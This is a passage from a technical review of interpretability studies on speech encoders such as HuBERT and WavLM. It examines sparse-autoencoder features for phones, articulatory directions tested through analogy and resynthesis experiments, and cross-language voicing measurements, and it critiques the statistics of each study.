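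The researchers also found a dictionary feature for the syllable "ba" while testing automatic descriptions, in which one program captions the audio that activates a dictionary feature and a language model summarises the captions. The summary for this one was "a man is speaking". *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found dictionary features for phonemes, in a model that generates speech instead of recognising it, and automatic descriptions again worked poorly for sounds. The descriptions were scored on how well they predicted which new examples would activate a dictionary feature, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Descriptions of text-related dictionary features scored 0.921 and those of audio-related ones 0.653. Forced alignment remains the better source of labels for phones.

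Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared dictionary features with classes of phones. He trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the output of the last feed-forward part of HuBERT large, using recordings from TIMIT, and aimed for about 3% of the features to be active per frame. He then examined the ten features whose activation varied most. Four responded most strongly to affricates, the sounds at the start of "chip" and "jam". Some others responded more to stops than to vowels, and three were active for every class.

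Affricates are defined by their manner of articulation, so these four features, which respond most strongly to affricates, fit the articulatory account better than the phone account. However, ten out of 4,096 features is a tiny sample, and choosing the most variable ones favours features with large values. English also has only two affricates, neither very common, so their averages are based on relatively few frames.

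Parra also argues that the ten features behave like event detectors because they activate in short, separate bursts. His plots mark the frames where a dictionary feature exceeds its own 99th percentile, so every feature is marked on 1% of frames, whatever it represents. The bursts could also come from the model's training. This version of HuBERT was fine-tuned with CTC to output letters, and CTC models typically output each letter on one or two frames, with a blank symbol in between. In the last layer, a burst may mean that the model is about to output a letter. Running the same analysis on a middle layer, or on HuBERT before fine-tuning, would help distinguish the two explanations.

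### Removing the letter "A"

To find out how many dictionary features hold the information about one vowel, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five speakers saying the names of English letters. They worked with the last layer of HuBERT and the letters A, E, I, O and U:

1. Rank the dictionary features by how well each one separates "A" from the other letters, using the Fisher score.
2. Remove the highest-ranked dictionary features that remain.
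3. Train a new classifier on everything that is left.
4. Measure how well it recognises each of the five letters, then return to step 2.

They measured recognition with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of "A"s the classifier finds and misses, $FP$ is the number of other letters it mistakes for "A", and $TN$ is the number it correctly rejects. Perfect recognition scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. Unlike accuracy, the MCC stays low for a classifier that always answers "not A".

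Recognition of "A" had almost entirely disappeared after 1,152 dictionary features, or 19% of the dictionary, were removed. The other vowel letters stayed above an MCC of 0.75 until more than 27% of the dictionary, about 1,660 features, was gone. Aparin and colleagues state in their abstract that 19–27% of the features must be removed to erase a concept, but in their experiment 27% is the point at which recognition of the other vowels begins to decline.

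They found similar results for the other letters. With the same kind of classifier, erasing a vowel always took more than 1,000 dictionary features. With a classifier that used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, it took 160 to 400.

The researchers conclude that information about phones is redundant and spread over many dictionary features. They contrast this with text models, where removing a few tens of dictionary features can erase a concept such as gender. They also see the gap between 19% and 27% as evidence that some dictionary features are specific to "A".

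### How much the removal test shows

The test set was small. The researchers split the recordings 5:2 between training and testing, balanced across speakers and letters, which suggests that each speaker said each letter seven times. That would make 125 recordings for training and 50 for testing, only ten of them "A"s. A classifier that found eight of those ten and mistook two other letters for "A" would have an MCC of exactly 0.75. So the other vowels could be "stable" by this standard even if the classifier missed a fifth of the recordings of each.

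Once "A" is gone, a classifier must mistake some of the "A"s for other letters, because if it still recognized the other four letters perfectly, it could find "A" by elimination. If it spread the ten "A"s evenly over E, I, O and U and made no other mistakes, each of those letters would have an MCC of about 0.87.

The number of dictionary features needed also depends heavily on the classifier. Without regularisation, a classifier with more inputs than training examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, even if the inputs are noise. After the first 1,152 removals, 4,992 dictionary features were left, far more than the number of training samples. If the classifier fails on new recordings, the information about "A" may be gone, or accidental patterns in the training data may outweigh it. The researchers acknowledge that the unregularised classifiers converged poorly and were numerically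 unstable, but still prefer them because a regularised classifier may miss information that is present. Both concerns are reasonable, so neither 160 nor 1,152 is a reliable count of the dictionary features that represent a vowel.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. Many dictionary features probably respond to music or noise and are inactive while somebody says the name of a letter, so removing them would make no difference. If only 3,000 of the 6,144 features were ever active in these recordings, the 1,152 would be 38% of the relevant ones. The later decline of the other vowels could then be partly because few active features remained.

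Letter names are also an awkward choice for studying vowels. The researchers chose the vowel letters for their simple articulation, but "A" is a diphthong that begins near the vowel of "bed" and ends near that of "bit". "I" and "O" are diphthongs too, and "U" begins with the consonant of "you". Only "E" is close to a single steady vowel. If one dictionary feature responded to the first half of "A" and another to the second half, both would help to recognise the letter, so there would be more features to remove even if the code for each phone had no redundancy. Because people said the letters in isolation, the test also doesn't cover vowels between consonants, where most vowels occur.

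Finally, the classifier was trained separately on the dictionary features, and HuBERT never processed the altered vectors. The experiment therefore measures where information about "A" can be found. A decisive ablation would remove units inside a working recogniser and compare errors on the target phone with errors on other phones.

### One or two to detect a vowel, hundreds to erase it

Despite these problems, the redundancy is probably real. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting with no dictionary features and adding them in order of their Fisher score. At layer 9 of HuBERT, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel among the others with high accuracy. So a couple of features are nearly sufficient to detect "A" in these recordings, yet erasing it takes at least 160.

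HuBERT's ordinary embedding dimensions passed the reverse test just as easily, so the test does not show any advantage of SAEs. However, erasing a vowel with the regularised classifier took fewer dictionary features than embedding dimensions. If even 400 of the 768 embedding dimensions had to be removed for some vowel, that would be more than half of them, compared with about 6% of the dictionary. This suggests that the SAE gathers information about a vowel into a smaller part of its code, though comparing percentages favours the dictionary because it is eight times as large.

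In the last HuBERT layer, only 219 of the 6,144 dictionary features were active on mostly the same frames as another feature, so the redundancy does not come from many copies of the same detector. The hundreds of features that contribute to "A" must overlap only partly. Some may respond to the start of the vowel and others to the end, or to different speakers. Others may respond to "E" or "O" and help to identify "A" when they are inactive.

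Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, found another sign that phones depend on many dictionary features at once. They trained SAEs on WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, varied the number of active dictionary features per frame, and trained recognisers on the result. With a dictionary of 4,608 entries for WavLM, the scores were:

| Active dictionary features per frame | PER | Speaker identification accuracy |
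| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 6.50% | 58.14% |
| 64 | 5.19% | 55.42% |
| 128 | 4.77% | 53.87% |
| 256 | 4.67% | 53.33% |

Increasing the number of active dictionary features from 32 to 256 removed 28% of the phone errors, with most of that gain reached by 128. The weaker activations must therefore also help to identify phones, because 32 active features would be enough if every phone had one strong feature. Speaker identification, by contrast, worked best with 32.

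In Whisper, about 50 active dictionary features per frame preserve nearly all the information needed for transcription. When Aparin and colleagues replaced one layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions, the WER on clean audiobook recordings rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%. This is good evidence that the dictionary as a whole is sufficient for transcription, but weaker evidence about phones, because the decoder can fill in some missing sounds using patterns of English it learned in training.

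*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, compared SAEs on seven audio encoders but did not examine phones. In CLAP, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight dictionary features on average. In the speech encoders, it was spread over larger sets of features that responded to a wider mixture of things. This fits the removal test, although the difference may depend on the kinds of labels the study used.

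### Do the same dictionary features appear twice?

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again gives a different dictionary. To see how much changes, Aparin and colleagues compared when the dictionary features were active. For two dictionary features, let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of frames on which they are active. Their intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

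A dictionary feature counts as covered if its IoU with some feature in the other dictionary is above 0.5. If each feature is active on 200 frames, they must share at least 134 of them. Two unrelated features that are each active on 50 out of every 6,144 frames would have an IoU of about 0.004, so a match would hardly ever happen by chance.

These are the numbers of matches out of 6,144, measured on 500 recordings from LibriSpeech:

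| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuBERT, two random starts | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT and Whisper | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |

The claim that over half of the dictionary features are stable holds for layers 10 (70%) and 12 (51%), but not for layer 1 (7%). The share for layer 12 also depends on the recordings, falling to 37% on music and 30% on other sounds. The paper reports this test only for HuBERT. For Whisper, it compares the finished dictionary with the same one halfway through training, which is a much easier test.

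Very few of HuBERT's dictionary features have a counterpart in Whisper (180 of 6,144, or 3%, in the last layer), even though the two models scored about equally well in the phoneme test. The researchers suggest that the models learn different concepts because their training data and training objectives differ. That may be true, but the measure would miss many similarities even if both dictionaries represented the same phones.

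For example, if HuBERT's dictionary has one feature that is active on every [m] and Whisper's has three that each cover a third of the [m]s, the IoU of each pair is at most 0.33 and none of them match. A small difference in timing can also prevent a match. If a feature in one model is active for three frames during each [m], and its counterpart in the other model is active for three frames but starts one frame later, they share two of the four frames in which either is active. Their IoU is then exactly 0.5, just short of a match.

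The 180 matched features are still enough for several per English phoneme. The researchers do not report what these features respond to, but only 13 matched on recordings of general sounds and 6 on music, so most of what the two dictionaries share seems to involve speech. A better comparison for phones would pool all the dictionary features labeled [m] in each model and check whether the two pools are active on the same frames.

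### Are dictionary features HuBERT's own units?

Nearly half of the dictionary features in HuBERT's last layer do not reappear when the SAE starts from different random weights. HuBERT is the same in both cases, so the exact form of these features depends on the SAE's starting weights. Calling one of them "HuBERT's [m] unit" would be a mistake, even if its precision for [m] is 90%.

The dictionary features that reappear are better candidates, but the two runs differed only in their random start. Changing the dictionary size, the number of active entries or the mixture of speech and music might well produce different entries for [m]. Aparin and colleagues also don't report whether the features with phoneme labels are more stable than the rest, which would be easy to check with the same data.

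Even a feature that appeared in every dictionary could reflect a pattern in the layer's vectors that HuBERT never uses. The evidence so far shows only that the last layers of HuBERT and Whisper contain directions that correspond fairly well to phonemes. How a dictionary divides those directions into entries depends partly on the experimenter's choices.

### Assigning units during training

In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues at Cambridge (2026) trained SAEs on WavLM Large and SPEAR, two encoders that learn from unlabelled audio. Each SAE has 5,120 dictionary features, 256 of them active per frame, and assigns every feature to one of two groups, called routes. The linguistic route has to support phone recognition, and the other has to support speaker identification. Where the recordings have suitable labels,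 the second route also has to support recognition of emotion, pitch and loudness.

Each route also has adversarial classifiers that are trained to extract the information that belongs in the other route, and training adjusts the SAE to make them fail. In the version with learned routing, the SAE can reassign dictionary features during the first 4,000 training steps, after which the groups are fixed.

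The researchers then trained new probes on each route. For SPEAR with learned routing, removing the adversaries made a dramatic difference:

| | PER, linguistic route | PER, speaker route | Speaker accuracy, linguistic route | Speaker accuracy, speaker route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With adversaries | 8.94% | 80.26% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Without adversaries | 4.75% | 12.36% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

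Without adversaries, a probe could recognise phones quite well from the dictionary features assigned to speakers, and identify speakers almost perfectly from those assigned to phones. Giving each group of features its own task was therefore not enough to separate phone and speaker information. This result agrees with the redundancy that Aparin and colleagues found, and is more convincing because the probes used thousands of recordings instead of a few dozen letter names.

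Separating the routes with adversaries nearly doubled the PER of the linguistic route, from 4.75% to 8.94%, so some of the information the SAE had to discard was useful for recognising phones. The results for WavLM were similar, with a PER of 9.40% from the linguistic route and 80.84% from the other, although the speaker could still be identified from the linguistic route in 14.8% of cases.

Guta and colleagues also combined pairs of SPEAR recordings by different speakers, taking the linguistic route from one and the speaker route from the other. A phone classifier still recognised more than 99% of the first recording's phones, and a speaker classifier identified the second recording's speaker in at least 97% of cases. This shows that the two kinds of information can be exchanged separately in the reconstructed vectors. But the SAE used phone and speaker labels to learn this separation, so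 the routes are not evidence that SPEAR or WavLM separates the information in the same way on its own. The researchers also didn't label dictionary features for individual phones, so the linguistic route could consist of phone units, articulatory units or both.

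## Articulatory features as directions: the [b] = [d] - [t] + [p] experiments

A difference of means gives a direction without a sparse autoencoder, so the result doesn't depend on a dictionary size or random starting weights. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the difference between [d] and [t] in a speech encoder matches the one between [b] and [p], as it should if the encoder has shared articulatory units. They then computed difference-of-means directions in the encoder and used them to change the sounds in recordings.

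### The analogy as a parallelogram

Suppose an encoder builds its vector for a stop by adding up vectors for the stop's properties. Let $s$ stand for what all stops share, $v$ for voicing, $l$ for the lips and $a$ for the ridge behind the teeth:

$$r_b = s + v + l, \quad r_p = s + l, \quad r_d = s + v + a, \quad r_t = s + a$$

Subtracting $r_t$ from $r_d$ leaves only $v$, and adding $v$ to $r_p$ gives $r_b$:

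$$r_p + (r_d - r_t) = s + l + v = r_b$$

The same sum also works as an analogy about place, because $r_p - r_t = l - a$ turns [d] into [b].

In two dimensions, with voicing as the first coordinate and place as the second, the phones could be [b] = (1, 1), [p] = (−1, 1), [d] = (1, −1) and [t] = (−1, −1). Then [d] − [t] is (2, 0), and adding it to [p] gives (1, 1), which is [b]. The four points form a parallelogram (here a square). If each phone instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the other three, [p] + [d] − [t] would be perpendicular to [b].

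Choi and colleagues used PanPhon to list every set of four phones in which the first pair differs in the same way as the second. A pair may differ in several articulatory features at once, as [b] and [t] do. The sets cover 19 of PanPhon's 21 features.

Occurrences of [b] vary, so in real speech the sum never matches exactly. The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They drew random occurrences of the four phones 1,000 times and compared the average similarity with two baselines:

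$$\overline{\cos}(r_b,\, r_{\text{not } b}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b,\, r_p + r_d - r_t) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b,\, r'_b)$$

The different-phone baseline compares [b] with random other phones, and the same-phone baseline compares it with other occurrences of [b]. An analogy succeeds if its similarity falls between the baselines and the 99% confidence intervals do not overlap. The success rate is the share of quadruplets whose analogy succeeds.

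### Success rates in English and 95 other languages

The researchers tested the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which each have 24 blocks and were trained only on English speech. They used 236 quadruplets from TIMIT and 468 from VoxAngeles, a collection of recorded words from 95 languages other than English. Of the VoxAngeles quadruplets, 316 (68%) contain at least one phone that TIMIT lacks.

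| Input | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC, computed on the whole recording | 19% | 19% |
| MFCC, computed on the phone alone | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main comparison uses the 19% figure for MFCCs, which makes all three encoders look far better than a plain description of the sound. An appendix reports that MFCCs do much better when each phone is cut out of the audio first. They then beat wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets and HuBERT on VoxAngeles, so only WavLM has a clear advantage on both. Choi and colleagues suspect the improvement comes from adjusting the loudness of each phone separately. The encoders do worse on phones cut out this way, presumably because they use the surrounding speech.

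WavLM's 93% is strong evidence that its success does not depend on having heard the phones in training. However, the test required at least 50 occurrences of each phone, and only 57 of the 567 phones in VoxAngeles met that requirement, so the result mostly concerns phones that are common across the archive.

HuBERT's fall from 94% to 45% may be due mostly to the archive recordings rather than to unfamiliar phones. HuBERT was trained only on audiobooks, while WavLM was also trained on spontaneous speech and artificially noisy recordings, which may make it better at handling archive recordings. Comparing VoxAngeles quadruplets that contain only English phones with the others would help to separate the two explanations.

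Choi and colleagues also tested XLSR-53, the multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, and two versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to recognise phones. Fine-tuning raised the success rate on TIMIT in nearly every layer. In Wav2vec2Phoneme, which was trained on the same collections as XLSR-53, the success rate rose sharply in the deepest layers. In MultIPA, which was trained on seven languages, the gains were mostly in earlier layers. The researchers suggest that training on more languages leads a model to learn more abstract phonological structure, but the two models also differ in their amount of training data, which could also explain the result.

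### Why the best layer differs between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

On TIMIT, HuBERT and WavLM scored highest in their last layer, while wav2vec 2.0 scored highest in a middle layer. Two differences in training could explain this: wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick the correct target from among decoys, and HuBERT is trained in more than one round.

Huo and Dunbar (2025) separated the effects of training objective and iterative refinement in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. They trained an ordinary HuBERT and a version that uses the decoy task for two rounds each, then measured how strongly weighted sums of each layer's dimensions correlate with phoneme labels. The correlation fell drastically after layer 9 of 12 in both first-round models but stayed high in both second-round models. The decoy task made no comparable difference. Longer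 training did not explain the result, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as two HuBERT rounds combined still behaved like a first-round model.

This is probably because the last layers have to produce the model's training targets. In HuBERT's first round, the targets are clusters of MFCCs, which match phones only roughly, so the last layers return to encoding more acoustic detail. In the second round, the targets are clusters from a middle layer of the earlier model, which match phones better.

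*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* supports this with probes on models saved during training. Phonemes were easiest to read from layer 5 after 250,000 updates of the first round, and from layer 9 after 250,000 updates of the second, which starts again from new random weights. In wav2vec 2.0, the best layer settled at 7 or 8 after about 20,000 updates. At the end of training, the probes' F1 for wav2vec 2.0 was 0.83 in layer 8 and 0.69 in layer 12.

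Layer 5 led by less than 0.002 at the end of the first round, and the study trained each model only once, so the change across groups of layers is more reliable than that lead. Between the end of the first round and the end of the second, average F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12 but hardly changed in the first three layers (0.67 and 0.68).

Both studies used encoders with 12 blocks, so their results may not hold for the large versions. WavLM's behaviour is consistent with its training targets, which are the same kind as HuBERT's.

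### Passing the test without a voicing direction

The different-phone baseline is easy to beat because [b] already resembles [p] and [d], which are also stops. Even if the encoder had no direction for voicing, [d] - [t] + [p] would probably resemble [b] more than a random vowel does.

For example, suppose an encoder has one number for "stop" and a separate number for each stop:

| Phone | Stop | [b] | [p] | [d] | [t] |
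| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [b] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [p] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| [d] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| [t] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [p] + [d] − [t] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The similarity between [b] and [d] − [t] + [p] is 0.35. If [b] has zero similarity to the phones that aren't stops, the different-phone baseline is below 0.1, because only a few of the 43 phones are stops. The analogy succeeds even though the differences [d] − [t] and [b] − [p] are perpendicular.

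A stricter test would require the sum to be closer to [b] than [p] or [d] is on its own. The encoder in the example would fail, since [p] alone has a similarity of 0.5 to [b]. Choi and colleagues do not report this comparison, but an appendix uses another measure that avoids the problem, the pairing consistency score. It compares the differences themselves:

1. Average all occurrences of each phone.
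2. Collect pairs that differ in the same articulatory features, such as [b] and [p], [d] and [t], and [g] and [k].
3. Calculate how similar the differences within these pairs are to one another.
4. Shuffle the second phones, so that [b] might be paired with [t], and calculate the similarities again.
5. Measure how well the similarity separates correct pairs from shuffled ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

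The encoder in the example would score 0.5. The real encoders scored higher than MFCCs and mel spectrograms. They also did reasonably well on phones absent from English, though less well than on familiar ones. These scores are better evidence for shared directions than the success rates, but they are based on far fewer cases (36 quadruplets from TIMIT and 112 from VoxAngeles).

The layers also differ less on the pairing consistency score, and the best ones are usually in the middle. So the last layer's lead in HuBERT and WavLM depends partly on the measure.

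The success rate can also be too strict. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, all the similarities are close to 1, which happens when a large constant dimension (as dimension 414 of WavLM Base may be) dominates the vectors. The order of the similarities then depends on ordinary distances in the remaining dimensions. Suppose every occurrence differs from its phone's average by a random error with a squared length of 1, and the squared distance between the averages of two different phones is typically 1.5:

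| Comparison with one occurrence of [b] | Squared distance |
| --- | --- |
| Another occurrence of [b] | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A random other phone | 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| [p] + [d] − [t], if the averages form a perfect parallelogram | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The sum combines the errors of three occurrences, so it is further from [b] than a random phone is, and the analogy fails even though the averages fit perfectly. This may explain some of wav2vec 2.0's low scores, as well as the 19% for MFCCs, whose similarities also cluster near 1. The pairing consistency score isn't affected, because subtracting one phone from another removes any constant they share.

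### Averaging over many phones

For the directions themselves, Choi and colleagues take the difference of means over many phones:

$$v_{\text{voice}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiceless})$$

The experiments use only consonants to calculate the directions for voicing and other consonant features, and only vowels to calculate those for vowel features. A direction calculated from 256 random occurrences on each side of the contrast is almost identical to the one calculated from the full dataset.

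The difference between a single pair of phones typically has a similarity of only about 0.5 to the full direction, even when both phones have hundreds of occurrences. The researchers point out that the phones in a pair often differ in several features, which lowers the similarity.

Even if every phone had its own perpendicular direction, the difference between two phones would have some similarity to the average feature direction, because each phone contributes to that average. With 15 voiced and 9 voiceless consonants, the difference between one voiced and one voiceless phone would have a similarity of 0.30 to the voicing direction. For nasality, with 3 nasals and 21 other consonants, the similarity would be 0.44. The observed 0.5 is higher, as the articulatory account predicts, but not by much. A fairer test would compare only pairs that differ in a single feature and leave those two phones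 out of the average.

These averages also mix articulatory features that tend to occur together. All three English nasals are voiced, but only 12 of the other 21 consonants are. Even if an encoder had a separate direction for each feature, the nasality direction calculated from these averages would contain 43% of the step from voiceless to voiced. Choi and colleagues found that the directions for nasality, voicing and sonority (which groups nasals with sounds such as [l] and [w]) resemble one another. Removing the "nasality direction" from an encoder will therefore probably damage its representation of voicing too.

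### Adding a direction and resynthesising the speech

The researchers then tested what these directions do to the sound. They trained a vocoder, a network that turns vectors from the last layer of WavLM back into audio. For each of 3,000 TIMIT recordings, they picked one phone at random, added a multiple of a direction to all its frames, and resynthesised the recording:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \lambda v$$

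They chose $\lambda$ at random between −5 and 5. A $\lambda$ of 1 moves the phone by the average difference between phones with the feature and phones without it. They then compared $\lambda$ with an acoustic measurement of the altered phone:

| Direction | Measurement | Expected change as λ rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High vowel | first formant | falls |
| Low vowel | first formant | rises |
| Back vowel | second formant | falls |
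| Rounded vowel | second formant | falls |
| Nasal | bandwidth of the first formant | falls |
| Sonorant | ratio of regular vibration to noise | rises |
| Strident (hissing) | average frequency of the spectrum | rises |
| Voiced | average frequency of the spectrum | falls |

All eight measurements changed in the expected direction, including for VoxAngeles languages that the researchers had not used to calculate the directions. The changes were gradual, so adding more of the voicing direction produced more voicing. Phones that already had a property changed less, since a sonorant can hardly become more sonorant. Directions calculated from MFCCs had little or no effect in the same experiment.

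The nasal result is hard to interpret because the researchers expect the bandwidth to fall as nasality rises, but write in the appendix that nasal sounds have a broader first formant. Both could be true, since a nasal vowel has a less sharp formant than an oral vowel, while a nasal consonant may have a clearer one than a stop or a fricative. An example in the paper is more convincing. When the researchers added the nasal direction to a [b], its burst weakened and a low-frequency murmur appeared, as in [m].

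In another example, the researchers added the rounding direction to [i], which lowered its formants together, as lip rounding does. English has no front rounded vowels like the one in French "tu", so WavLM could not have learned one from its training data. A unit for rounding that is separate from the units for individual vowels would explain this result well.

This experiment does not show that WavLM uses the directions. The researchers altered the vectors from its last layer, so only the vocoder processed them, and it had learned separately to turn such vectors into sound. In this respect the vocoder is like a probe that produces sound instead of labels.

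Researchers could test whether a model uses the voicing direction by adding it in a middle layer of a WavLM fine-tuned for transcription and checking whether the model transcribes "pat" as "bat".

A regular pattern of differences also need not reflect phones or articulatory features. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues studied speech models optimised to recognise words. They found a linear pattern connecting English nouns and verbs to their regular inflected forms, but it did not directly track phonological or morphological units.

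### Components found without phone labels

Choi and colleagues' method used labels for which phones were voiced. *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (Nakamura, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses independent component analysis (ICA) to look for directions without labels. ICA first transforms a layer's activations so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then rotates the axes until the values along them are as statistically independent as possible. Nakamura and colleagues assumed that most values on each axis are near zero and a few are large, which resembles the sparsity of an SAE.

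They extracted 100 components from the last layer of WavLM Large, using 187,737 phone occurrences from TIMIT, and examined the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring occurrences on each component. Component 1 had [b] at one end and [p] at the other. Component 21 contrasted [z] with [s], component 61 contrasted [g] with [k], and component 94 contrasted [f] with the "th" of "thin". Other components separated variants of one phoneme, such as an ordinary [m] and an [m] that forms a syllable by itself.

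Voicing appears on a different component for each of the three pairs, but this does not rule out a single voicing unit. The researchers displayed only components whose five highest occurrences were all one phone and whose five lowest were also all one phone. This rule would exclude a component that represented voicing in general, with [b], [d] and [z] at one end and [p], [t] and [s] at the other. The ten most extreme of 187,737 occurrences are also little evidence of where the rest fall on a component.

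The components did not make WavLM's information easier to use, either. Nakamura and colleagues trained recognisers on clusters of WavLM's vectors, and applying ICA before clustering raised the character error rate on clean audiobooks from 1.5% to 1.7%. For XLS-R, a multilingual encoder, ICA lowered the rate from 3.2% to 2.5%. The WavLM test used layer 21, whereas they had found the phone contrasts in the last layer.

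### Neighbouring phones in the same frame

A single frame can also contain articulatory features of the phones around it. In March 2026, Choi, Yeo and colleagues repeated the analogy test in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, using only the middle frame of each phone. The test worked about as well as it did with the average of all the phone's frames, and often better. They then used the same frame to test analogies about the previous and next phones. Some of these analogies also held in the encoders' later layers, but almost none held for phones two positions away.

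If an encoder used the same voicing direction for the current phone and the previous one, the voicing part of the sum would be the same for [s] after [b] as for [b] after [s]. The encoder could tell them apart by using a separate direction for each position.

To see whether WavLM does this, the researchers calculated a voicing direction for the previous phone:

$$v^{-1}_{\text{voice}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiceless})$$

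Here $r$ is still the middle frame of the current phone. They did the same for eight articulatory features and five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead. Directions for different positions were close to perpendicular. The feature directions were arranged similarly at each position, with high opposite low and nasality close to voicing. The directions were shorter for phones farther from the current one.

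Near-perpendicular directions are unremarkable on their own, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. It is more informative that the same pattern repeats at every position, which suggests that WavLM has several copies of one articulatory code, each in its own subspace, with nearer phones represented more strongly.

Which copy is stronger changes at phone boundaries. Just before a voiceless phone gives way to a voiced one, the "next phone is voiced" direction is stronger than the "current phone is voiced" direction, and just after, it is weaker. Averaged over many boundaries in TIMIT, the strengths of the two directions cross at the frame where human annotators put the boundary.

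In other studies, a neuron that is active during the [ah] before an [m] may therefore represent "the next phone is nasal" rather than respond to [m] too early. Silencing the current-phone code during an [m] would also leave information about the [m] in the representation of each neighbouring phone.

### Recognising phones from 47 numbers

If these directions contain most of what distinguishes phones, a recogniser should be able to work from them alone. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, published in July 2026, describes such a recogniser, called SPAM. It reduces each frame in the last layer of WavLM Large from 1,024 numbers to at most 47: two for each of PanPhon's 21 articulatory features, one for silence, and four for the closure and release of stops.

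SPAM projects the frame onto each direction and rescales the result so that the average phone with the property gets 2 and the average phone without it gets −2. An S-shaped function then turns these values into numbers between 0 and 1. SPAM chooses the phone whose expected properties, as listed in PanPhon, have the highest average. It can therefore recognise a phone that never occurred in its labelled data. Calculating the directions from 18 TIMIT recordings, less than a minute of speech, works about as well as using the full three hours.

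SPAM finds phone boundaries by combining abrupt changes in these numbers with changes in the spectrogram and with the trace that the previous phone leaves in the current frame. On VoxAngeles it placed boundaries better than two fine-tuned WavLM models designed for the task, with an R-value (a measure of boundary accuracy, where 100 is perfect) of 75.1 against 66.5 and 63.0. On TIMIT it did worse than both, with 80.0 against 85.8 and 89.6. The trace added only about one point on TIMIT and 0.6 on VoxAngeles.

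The paper reports recognition errors as the phone feature error rate, which is like the PER except that a wrong phone costs less if it shares most of its articulatory features with the right one:

| Recogniser, all based on WavLM and TIMIT labels | TIMIT | VoxAngeles | Average of three multilingual sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM fine-tuned with CTC | 7.2% | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| WavLM fine-tuned to label every frame | 8.7% | 40.2% | 34.2% |
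| SPAM | 22.9% | 24.3% | 28.9% |
| SPAM with the correct boundaries | 11.1% | 8.4% | |

SPAM loses much less accuracy than the fine-tuned models when tested on languages other than English, but the CTC model still makes fewer errors on all three multilingual sets. Most of SPAM's errors come from misplaced boundaries. With the correct boundaries, its error rate falls by more than half, which suggests that the 47 numbers retain much of the information about phones.

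Results on unfamiliar phones are the most relevant to the two accounts of [m]. If WavLM had only a unit for each English phone, a voicing direction calculated from TIMIT would just be a sum of those units, and there would be no reason to expect it to work for a phone outside English. With the correct boundaries, SPAM's error rate on VoxAngeles was 6.4% for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4% for phones that don't.

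The small gap favours articulatory units, but the measure penalises near misses only lightly. French [y], the vowel of "tu", differs from [i] only in rounding. If all 21 features count equally, a recogniser that always mistook [y] for [i] would have an error rate of only about 5% on that vowel. An error rate of 9.4% corresponds to about two wrong features per phone, so SPAM could reach it without identifying many of the unfamiliar phones correctly. The paper does not report how often SPAM chose exactly the right phone, or the score of a recogniser that always answers with the closest English phone. SPAM would have to beat that score to show that WavLM represents the unfamiliar sound itself.

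## Whether languages share the same units

Although WavLM learned only from English, it passed most of the analogy tests on other languages in *[b] = [d]*. That suggests one set of units can serve many languages. But languages draw the boundaries between their phonemes in different places, so "sharing" could mean several things:

- The same unit responds to the same sound in every language.
- Languages share a direction, such as one for voicing, but place the boundary between two phonemes at different points along it.
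- Each language has its own units, even for sounds that are physically alike.

### Voicing in English, Spanish and Thai

To produce a [p] or [b], a speaker closes the lips and then releases them. Voice onset time (VOT) is the delay between the release and the start of vocal-fold vibration, and it is negative if the vibration starts first. Lisker and Abramson (1964), in *A Cross-Language Study of Voicing in Initial Stops*, measured it in several languages. For stops at the start of isolated words, the averages were about:

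| Language | /b/ | /p/ | /pʰ/ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1 ms | 58 ms | |
| Spanish (Puerto Rican) | −138 ms | 4 ms | |
| Thai | −97 ms | 6 ms | 64 ms |

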